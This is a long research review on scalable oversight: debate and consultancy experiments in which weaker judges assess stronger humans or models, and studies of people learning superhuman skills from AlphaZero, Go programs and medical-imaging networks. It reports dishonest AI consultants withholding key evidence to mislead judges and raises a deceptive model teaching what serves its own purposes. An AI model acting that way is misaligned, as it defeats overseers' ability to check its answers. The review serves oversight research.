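### Debates about a story

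In a debate, two speakers argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Several groups have tested this with QuALITY stories, usually keeping only the right answer and one tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

The earliest experiments let the judge see the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired professional writers to argue for each answer and pick supporting quotations, then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to decide. Workers who saw only the story were the least accurate, and those who saw the story and the quotations were the most accurate. Showing others the arguments as well brought no clear benefit, and a quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

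The arguments may have failed because their writers worked separately and never answered each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), much of the same team added counter-arguments, picked the 16 strongest of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. With only a weak incentive to abstain when unsure, the judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant. Judges who can search the story themselves benefit from being shown the relevant passage, but they seem to gain little from a debate about it.

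In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story. They saw only the question, the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, many of them from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single speaker who must defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to show that either method worked better.

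The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. With unlimited rounds they could have shown the judge all of it, which would have closed the gap, so Michael and colleagues deducted points from the judge's score for every extra round. The judge had to reach a reliable judgement from little evidence, and dishonest consultants exploited this. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had withheld a key piece of evidence, and there was no opponent to reveal it.

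Judges and debaters came from the same pool of students, so a student who judged one debate could argue in the next one about a different story. The debaters had an advantage over the judge because they had read the story, but they had no skill that she lacked. Michael and colleagues call this "a limited notion of expertise gap" and say it is unclear how the result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge, or to differences in reasoning and persuasion.

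*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known result from debate between AI models. It used stronger debaters than the 2023 study and selected each model's most persuasive arguments from 16 attempts.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

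In earlier tests, people who had the text scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. Measured against that score, debate closed 97% of the gap between human judges without the text and readers who had it. But Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so 89% is probably too low for this set. If readers would have scored 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap.

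The judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped debaters defend right answers more than wrong ones. When judges heard from a single consultant instead, more persuasive consultants misled them more often.

### Why verified quotations matter

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debaters could support their claims about a story with quotations, and a program checked whether those exact words appeared in the story. The researchers told judges to trust only the quotations that passed. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain sabotaged the engine, and one debater claims that he confesses on the last page, quoting him as saying "I did it." If the captain is actually talking about breaking a vase, the other debater can quote the sentence before to show this.

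Khan and colleagues point out that without the program, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which his answer was right, and a judge without the text could not tell. They limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can offer verified evidence. For other subjects they suggest other sources of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They also note that a stronger model may have learned things in training that it cannot easily cite.

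The judge is therefore less helpless than she seems. She can't read the story, but she knows that every marked quotation is accurate, she understands every word of it, and the opposing debater can search the same text for contradicting evidence. A radiologist who sees a tumour in a scan has nothing comparable to quote, because pointing to the tumour still shows an untrained judge only a grey smudge.

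### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of disadvantage for a judge, being unable to see a text and being less able than the debaters. All the participants were AI models. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of varying strength, including Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, judged. The experiments covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. On three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On five others, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, both sides had only the question and the possible answers, so any advantage came from what the stronger model knew or could work out. The ninth task added images, which both sides could see.

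Debate beat consultancy throughout. But a judge can also ignore everybody and answer for herself, and debate has to beat that as well to be worth the trouble. When the debaters had a hidden article, it did so for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did better answering alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant difference.
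- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as strong as the debaters, did worse with debate.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since they were weaker than the debaters but probably strong enough to follow their arguments. Results with these two judges indicate that debate helps slightly or not at all. Debate also brought no significant benefit on the image task.

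A likely reason is that debaters have to supply something different for each gap. If the judge lacks an article, a debater may be able to settle the question with one well-chosen sentence. If she can't follow a calculation, the debaters give her two calculations, and she must still decide which contains the mistake.

When articles were hidden from the judges, every judge, even a weak reader, did better if allowed to read the article than if it relied on other models' arguments. This doesn't count against debate when the judge cannot have the text, but such cases are rarer than the experiments might suggest. Overseers can usually open a file, and are more likely to lack the time to read it or the ability to understand it.

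In another comparison, a single consultant chose which answer to defend, as an ordinary chatbot does. Judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate where one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. For training, catching more errors may well matter more than accepting every right answer, because a judge who approves whatever answer a model chooses will reinforce its mistakes.

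No people took part in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their model judges were at a disadvantage in debates because developers train models mostly to answer questions directly. The researchers also did not train their debaters to debate.

### Half an hour with the whole web

Internet access did not close the gap between non-experts and experts on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing would give 25%. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later identified as flawed.

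GPQA tests an assumption behind many oversight experiments, that the overseer mainly needs access to information. It was not itself an oversight experiment, because its non-experts had no AI system to supervise. Most of the science behind such exam questions is in textbooks and papers, and the non-experts were free to look for it. They scored only nine percentage points above guessing, while experts scored 40 to 49 points above it. The non-experts may not have known what to search for, or how to combine several findings. Some of them could presumably learn the subject, as the experts did, but that takes years.

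The question writers specifically designed the questions to defeat searching, so the figure does not mean that searching is generally useless. Even the experts missed at least a quarter of the questions, so the answer key is open to dispute.

Kenton and colleagues used GPQA questions in two forms. In one, the debaters had an article explaining the answer and could quote it to the judge, while in the other nobody had an article. The scientific question is the same in both, but a written explanation is enough to change the kind of gap, because part of the judge's problem is then getting access to it. If only an AI system knew the explanation, an article written by that system would not give the judge an independent source.

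### Better models leave people less to add

The assistant in the 2022 trial was wrong on about four questions in ten, so its users had plenty to correct. In 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported two studies that tried to help human judges working with much more accurate models. One followed Bowman and colleagues' design closely. In the other, researchers recruited more committed participants, let them check the model's claims with an unrestricted web search, and compared a structured form of assistance with reading the model's case for its answer. Neither study found an overall advantage for the groups that got special assistance.

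A good model is hard to improve on because a judge has few errors to correct and many correct answers to spoil. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a judge catches half of the model's errors but wrongly overrules one in 15 of its correct answers. If the model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, she corrects 20 of its 40 errors and spoils four correct answers, so the score rises to 76. If the model answers 90 correctly, the same judge corrects five errors and spoils six correct answers, so the score falls to 89. She would have kept the score at 90 by accepting every answer.

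In high-stakes work, catching five errors might matter more than spoiling six correct answers. But the net loss in accuracy affects how to interpret earlier successes. *Confirmation bias* notes that debate had beaten consultants whom researchers forced to argue for the wrong answer half the time. According to the paper, no known published test had shown human judges using any oversight protocol to outperform people who consulted a modern frontier model that was free to argue for the answer it thought right.

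### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges who know nothing about a science-fiction story have no initial reason to prefer one answer, but many real overseers start with strong views. More recent experiments test whether debate can overcome those views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked judges with prior beliefs to assess claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and debate again did better than a single consultant. GPT-4o without further instructions scored about the same as the human judges, but AI models with human personas did significantly better than both.

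*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines the same problem further by comparing people with AI judges in a design that prevents either from already knowing the answer, so any improvement must come from the debate. If the conclusion in its title is right, any experiment that uses a weak model in place of a person may make debate look less useful than it is. Khan and colleagues' human judges also beat their model judges under every protocol, although the COVID-19 study shows that people don't always do better.

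Prior beliefs can mislead a judge even when she has all the facts. If she is convinced that a treatment works, she might read every relevant trial and still discount the ones that found no effect. Debate gives her an opponent to challenge her belief, which she may need as much as information.

Model judges remain useful because they are cheap and researchers can vary their strength. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses them to test whether a weaker model can score a stronger one's answers well enough for training, and concludes in favour of debate. It also describes 2025 work by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games, including the party game Mafia and a search for hidden flaws in code. At a given difference in skill, debate had the highest success rate of the methods they tested. But every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger,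 which suggests that the size of a gap matters as well as its kind.

### A customer who can't describe what she wants

In ordinary use, an overseer often has to say what she wants before she has an answer to judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, from February 2026, tests a way to help people specify a website. Its system divides the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. She can also reply that she doesn't care or doesn't know. The system uses her answers to decide what to ask next, then writes a requirements document.

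The researchers measured what share of the requirements in a target document appeared in the result. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55.4% and an ordinary conversation scored 35.9%, which gives the paper its headline claim of a 54% improvement. But Google's own coding tool scored 46.4% without asking the user anything, and the system improved on that by 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system beat an ordinary conversation by only 9%.

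In this study, an AI model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert user in 37 test cases, and another model did the main scoring. The researchers also hired one human non-expert, who worked through ten cases. The match with the target improved as this person answered more questions, which is encouraging, but one person's results are weak evidence about non-experts in general.

The model also lacks some knowledge, because it has to find out what the user wants. The user knows what she wants but lacks the vocabulary to say it, and a list of options can supply that in seconds. Someone who would never think to write "users can reset their password by email" can easily tick it. The experiment gave both the simulated and the human users their requirements in advance, so it mainly tested how well the system could draw those requirements out. It did not test whether a non-expert would notice that the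 finished website stored passwords insecurely.

### The gaps that remain untested

| Experiment | What the overseer lacked | Could she check claims against a source? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | Specialised knowledge | No | 57% alone, 75% with the model |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | Time to read | Yes, for five minutes | 49% alone, 77% with the model |
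| Parrish and colleagues, one round of arguments | Time to read | Yes, for 90 seconds | Quotations helped, arguments did not |
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | Time to read | Yes, for up to five minutes | No significant effect |
| Michael and colleagues | The story | Verified quotations only | 84% with human debaters, 74% with a consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | Verified quotations only | People: 60% alone, 88% with debate |
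| Kenton and colleagues, hidden article | The article | Verified quotations only | Debate helped all but the weakest model judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, nothing hidden | Knowledge and reasoning ability | No | Small benefit from debate or none |
| GPQA, as summarised in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* | Scientific training | Yes, anything on the web | 34%, against 65% for experts |
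| *Confirmation bias*, second study | Knowledge to check an accurate model | Yes, anything on the web | No overall advantage from assistance |
| *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* | Ability to specify software | Only her own wishes | Closer match, mostly with simulated users |

Debate has most clearly helped human judges in experiments where researchers created an information gap by hiding a story, a gap the judge could have closed by reading for half an hour. Bowman and colleagues' exam questions come closer to testing ordinary expertise. People did well on them with an AI assistant, but the assistant was error-prone, and one participant in five could mostly answer the questions unaided. Evidence on gaps in reasoning ability comes mainly from experiments in which weak AI models judge stronger ones, and debate has helped much less consistently there.

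None of these experiments tests an overseer who lacks trained perception, such as a volunteer checking a radiologist's reading of a scan. Kenton and colleagues' image task comes closest, but its judge and debaters were the same model, so neither side was better at interpreting images. None of the experiments isolates a concept gap either. GPQA's non-experts probably lacked some concepts, since half an hour of reading about quantum chemistry is little help to someone who doesn't know what an orbital is. But we can't tell from their scores how many of their mistakes came from missing concepts and how many from missing facts or poor reasoning. The non-experts also had no AI system to explain anything to them.

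Researchers could test this more directly by having people judge debates on subjects they have never studied, with no explanatory article for anyone to quote, and then asking the judges to explain their verdicts.

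## Superhuman machine skill that people have and have not learned

In every experiment so far, some person already had what the overseer lacked. To test whether people can learn from machines that are clearly better than any human, researchers need a subject where such machines exist, and chess is the most convenient. Programs have beaten world champions since 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

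In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters some of what AlphaZero knows. They name three possible sources of superhuman ability: a machine may compute more than a person can, reason in new ways about things people already know, or have knowledge that people lack. They study the last two and call both superhuman knowledge. They leave out the first because computing capacity can't be transferred to a human, as they note in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

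If a machine outplays people only because it searches more, they have a skill gap that teaching can't close. A new way of reasoning also creates a skill gap, but people could practise it. New knowledge may involve a concept gap, where people must first learn an idea they have no word for. These three sources of advantage are hard to separate in an actual game, because AlphaZero picks its moves by combining a trained neural network with a search through possible continuations.

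*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be decoded from the numbers inside the network, although it was not trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for the concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. Their best-known example of such knowledge is a Go move, move 37 of the second game in the 2016 match in which DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

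### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into thousands of numbers, called activations, in each of several layers. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. They assume that each concept has a set of weights for which the weighted sum of the activations is high when the concept is present. Finding these weights is difficult when the concept isn't known in advance.

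The researchers begin with positions where two versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves. The versions differ by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. AlphaZero learned whatever separates them late in its training, and what it learns late is more likely to be sophisticated.

For each position, the researchers take the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers and compare it with lines the search rejected. They then look for weights v that

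make Σ|vᵢ| as small as possible, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a rejected one. Keeping the sum small forces most of the weights to zero, which strips out irrelevant activations. (All-zero weights would satisfy the inequality as printed, so a working version has to demand some margin.) If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way.

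Suppose each position produced only three activations. After two moves, they are (3, 1, 5) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 6) in the rejected one. After four moves, they are (4, 0, 5) and (2, 2, 4). Only the first activation is higher in the preferred line both times, so putting all the weight on it gives a candidate concept. The layers Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations each.

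This produces many candidates, some of which describe only one position. The first filter therefore tests whether a candidate can be taught to another AI system. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that plays chess competently but picks the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. The researchers train it on some of those positions and test it on the rest. For comparison, they also train it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any examples from a stronger player might help. For the concepts in the published results, training on the concept's positions worked better than training on random ones, and 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that had originally required 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

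Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6% of the candidates at this stage. They attribute the losses to the requirement for a student that agrees with AlphaZero less than 20% of the time. They would discard a candidate with no such student however easy it was to learn, so the 97.6% doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's ideas that cannot be taught.

The second filter selects for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the grandmasters' games 7,857. The researchers then tried to rebuild each candidate concept from the main directions in each set of games and kept the concepts that the directions from AlphaZero's games always reproduced more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the candidates left after the first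 filter, so about 175 of every 10,000 would survive both.

The novelty score measures what appears in human games, which isn't quite the same as what humans know. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it, or avoid it because it is risky for a player who gets tired.

### Four world champions

Four current or former world champions each worked on three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the continuations AlphaZero calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

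| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version lists the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be seven out of 16. The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before learning a concept and two of four afterward. In one of the puzzles for that concept, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further to attack a knight, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn one square, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which is usually a terrible trade. The trade works here because the pawn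 move leaves Black's king exposed. White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

Chess players have provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens for centuries, but combining the two surprised the grandmaster, who called the idea useful though "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly, but they admit that their description may miss much of its depth and that it isn't obvious what the example puzzles have in common. The grandmaster got better at applying the concept even though nobody involved could properly state it.

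After players watched AlphaZero's solutions, their scores on new examples rose for eight of the 13 concepts, but stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty as possible reasons. Some concepts may also be harder to learn from four examples.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, reported as statistically significant, but the evidence is too weak to rely on heavily. Scores changed on ten concepts and rose on eight of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises would occur about one time in 18.

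The design has other weaknesses. The puzzles before and after the lesson were different, and although the researchers assigned them at random, a few easy ones in the last phase could account for much of the rise. There was no comparison group of champions who studied random AlphaZero games, so nobody can tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just got into the habit of looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, though they think top players already look for such moves. A correct answer meant AlphaZero's answer, so a player who found a different and equally good move would have received no credit. The first filter tested whether a neural network could learn a concept from another version of itself, which may differ from teaching a person, as the paper's 2023 version acknowledges.

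Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It makes it plausible that some of AlphaZero's lead can be taught in a short time, at least to the very best players. The researchers chose champions because they suspected that only players at that level could learn such ideas, and they say other pupils might need other methods.

### Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go is less controlled but draws on far more data. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016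 and the release of similar programs in 2017.

Professional players also began to play novel moves earlier in the game, and those moves were much better than before. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in their records of earlier play. Before superhuman programs appeared, these moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, they scored only 0.09 points lower.

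Perhaps they had only memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They discarded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched the program's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence with no precedent, so a memorised answer is rarely available, yet these moves improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Those improved as well.

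This is good evidence that professionals learned something they could apply to new positions, but weaker evidence of what they learned. Better judgement of positions, new general principles or a willingness to break old rules would each produce the same pattern.

A natural experiment suggests that the programs improved play, though other changes after 2016 might also have helped. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI and elite players, describes Korean players in the army who had no access to the programs. Their play did not improve significantly, but their peers' play did. The review also reports that professionals' improvement levelled off in less than two years, at about two percentage points, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

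Human players have learned a lot but remain far behind the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's was 5,185. Taken at face value, those ratings mean that a player rated 3,900 would score about one point in every 1,600 games against AlphaGo Zero. Machines also kept improving. In 2017, a version called AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 a few months later.

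People may also learn more from machines in Go and chess than they would in other fields, because players can study millions of recorded games and use a free program to analyze any position. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example, so far, of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

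Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They had little reason to think that these photographs revealed a patient's sex until 2018, when Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network to identify it with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. This means that, given randomly chosen photographs of one man and one woman, the network ranks them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues later reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021).

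Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tried to teach people the skill. They built their own network, which classified 82.9% of photographs correctly. They covered one small part of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded how the network's output changed. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye, mattered most often. They looked through hundreds of photographs, found that angles between certain blood vessels differed between the sexes, and chose the angle that people could judge most easily.

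They put this into an online quiz with a tutorial, 50 practice photographs with immediate feedback and 50 test photographs. About 210 people finished it, and they averaged 54%, when guessing would get 50%. The best scored around 70%, and combining everybody's answers gave 58%. The ophthalmologists did no better than the rest.

A one-page lesson on where to look made novice chick sexers much more accurate, but the bead they learned to look for carries most of the information about a chick's sex. The angle between two veins carries only a little of the information about a person's sex in a retina. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a computer given all the features people had managed to name, including the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the tissue around it, reached an AUC of 0.78. The networks must therefore use something else, or combine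 the known features in a way that simple formulas miss.

In a second, more successful attempt, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, studied their network's behaviour to generate ideas about how male and female retinas differ. Nine of the 14 ideas held up at first, and five of those held up again on new photographs. Male eyes, for example, had longer blood vessels with more branches. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing sex at chance level, no better than 31 non-experts. The ophthalmologists' scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, which is very large relative to the spread between people, though a small rise in accuracy can produce an effect of that size if everyone starts at about 50%.

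Nobody has given people nearly as much practice as the networks had. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that Poplin and colleagues' training set had 1,779,020 images. At ten seconds per image, a person would need nearly 5,000 hours to see them all once, which is about two and a half years of full-time work. The poor results after 50 practice photographs are therefore weak evidence of what a determined trainee could achieve. However, there is no obvious reason for anyone to spend years learning to guess this fact, since the patient could supply it.

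### A signal that nobody has named

People have learned less from the X-ray case. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from other hospitals. Radiologists know of no feature that would let them do the same.

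The obvious explanations the researchers tested could not account for much. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the pattern of diseases gave 0.61. The signal remained when the images were cropped, and even when they were filtered until a human viewer could hardly recognise them as X-rays. No single region contained the signal, so there was no equivalent of the optic disc to point to.

Race is a social category that patients report on a form, so the signal networks use to predict it from x-rays may not be anatomical. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings used to take and process the images affect the networks' predictions. If hospitals tend to x-ray different groups of patients in slightly different ways, a network could use those differences to predict race. The missing knowledge might then be a simple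 fact about equipment that people could easily understand once someone found it.

An overseer in this position cannot tell whether she lacks information, trained perception or a concept, so she doesn't know which remedy to try. A network that can detect race might also use it when diagnosing disease, and a radiologist who checked its work image by image would have no way to notice.

### Perfect play that nobody can follow

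Endgame tablebases achieve superhuman skill through computation alone, without any strategy or concepts. A tablebase lists every possible chess position with a small number of pieces, along with its result under perfect play. To build one, a program starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks the positions where a player can checkmate in one move, then the positions where every move by the opponent leads to a marked position, and so on until there are no more positions to mark.

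The complete chess endgame tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, cover more than 400 trillion positions. From some of these positions, a forced win takes over 500 moves. Strong players who go through these lines usually can't explain why one move is better than another until the end is near. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé had the same trouble with an earlier, shorter example, whose moves he knew were correct but could not understand.

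Yet people have quickly learned some things from tablebases. Chess books used to treat two bishops against a knight as generally drawn. In 1983, Ken Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops normally win, in up to 66 moves. That result closes an information gap, so anyone can learn it in a few seconds, but knowing it doesn't give a player the skill to play the 66 moves.

People can sometimes learn a machine's skill with effort. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat a tablebase within 50 moves with a queen against a rook. He failed because the program defended in ways that no textbook recommended. After a couple of weeks of study, he tried again from another position and won the rook on the fiftieth move, though perfect play would have taken only 31.

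Some parts of the same table can therefore take much longer to learn than others. A person can learn a pattern that many entries share, but entries without a pattern have to be memorized one by one, as with the clinic that treats an arbitrary subset of its patients. At ten seconds per position, going through all 400 trillion positions would take more than 120 million years. Nobody knows how much of the play in the longest wins follows a pattern that people have yet to notice.

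### Asking the model to teach

AlphaZero can't answer questions, so Schut and colleagues had to extract its ideas mathematically and present them as puzzles. They suggest letting players try their own moves against the program, so that its replies would show them why their plans fail. A language model allows more, because a pupil can tell it what she finds confusing.

Been Kim, who co-wrote the AlphaZero work, has since taken up that possibility. In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should gradually work out what its user understands and adapt its explanations, as a good teacher does. They hope that people could learn superhuman concepts this way. Success is hard to measure because each user's replies change the lesson, so no two people get the same one. They warn that the approach suits high-stakes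 safety work less well, because a deceptive model could teach whatever served its purposes.

Some concepts may need new words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Kim and colleagues add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only that word's internal representation, using examples of a concept such as flattery or short answers. They ask the model what the word means, then test the definition by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaves the same way. Many definitions pass, but some work through what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that change the model's behaviour as the concept would but seem unrelated to it to a human reader.

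Those synonyms show a danger in using one machine to decide what another can teach people. A person may learn nothing from a definition that works perfectly on a model. Researchers have to test whether humans can use a lesson, and they have run few such tests outside games and images.

### Are some ideas closed to people?

Dieck and colleagues end their letter on retinas by suggesting that the remaining features may be unknown "or even unconceivable to us". Philosophers have argued for decades over whether anything could be inconceivable to humans.

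The philosopher Colin McGinn gave this idea its usual name, cognitive closure, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys, for instance, are closed to the electron. Electrons are still real and natural, and McGinn thinks that whatever links the brain to consciousness may be just as natural and closed to humans. The linguist Noam Chomsky had earlier distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not equipped to solve. A rat, for example, can learn many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky reasons that a mind is a biological organ, and the structure that makes it good at some tasks will make it bad at others.

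The physicist David Deutsch rejects this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with pencil and paper. Deutsch argues that another mind could therefore have an advantage only in speed and memory, both of which people can add by using machines. He concludes that humans can understand anything that can be explained.

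The weak point is the step from carrying out a program to understanding it. A patient clerk could work through all of AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand and choose the same moves without learning anything about chess. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules. Deutsch can reply that his case rests instead on people's ability to invent new concepts, as they did with germs, and that he sees no reason why that ability should ever run out.

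McGinn's analogy with animals also has a weak point, which Daniel Dennett identified in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey can neither ask nor answer questions about electrons, whereas humans can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, and they have writing, mathematics and several thousand years of other people's work to help them. A defender of closure can reply that being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. The disagreement depends on whether the human capacity to form concepts is general or only wider than a monkey's.

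None of the machine cases settles whether there are gaps no human can close. Grandmasters learned only some of AlphaZero's ideas, but their lesson was short. The X-ray signal remains unexplained, but people also couldn't explain the bead on the chick until someone knew where to look. A tablebase may contain no explanation beyond the list itself. If so, Deutsch would not count it as something people have failed to understand.

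### Learning in time

Even if Deutsch is right that people can learn every idea a system has, an overseer with a deadline can't use the ideas that take too long to learn. Some ideas may also be closed to her, as McGinn argues, but that may not matter if her decision doesn't depend on them. She will rarely know which kind of gap she faces, and in either case the sensible first step is to try to learn and to track how fast she is learning.

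Learning speed matters even more because AI systems keep changing. Professional Go players took up to two years to absorb what they could from superhuman programs, while a much stronger version replaced AlphaGo Master within months. Suppose a developer replaces its system every six months and an overseer needs 18 months to understand one. She would have to approve or reject three new versions before she understood the first. What she learned would still be useful unless the versions had little in common, and some of what Go players learned from one program surely helped them with the next.

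## Checking an answer without understanding it

An overseer who cannot learn in time what a system knows may still be able to check what it produces, since checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture without saying a word, as Eric Temple Bell later told it. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one side of the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the other, and sat down when the two results matched. Cole told Bell that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. His audience could check the multiplication in a few minutes without knowing how he had found the factors.

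In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. One example is whether a school can fit all its lessons into a week without clashes. Most computer scientists believe that some of these questions can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. A head teacher who could never devise the timetable herself can still check a finished one, without gaining the skill to make it, by looking for clashes such as a teacher who is in two rooms at once.

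She is much worse off if the program reports that no timetable exists, because she must then either rule out every possible arrangement or trust the program. The claim that a piece of code has no security hole is negative in the same way.

### Two graphs and a coin

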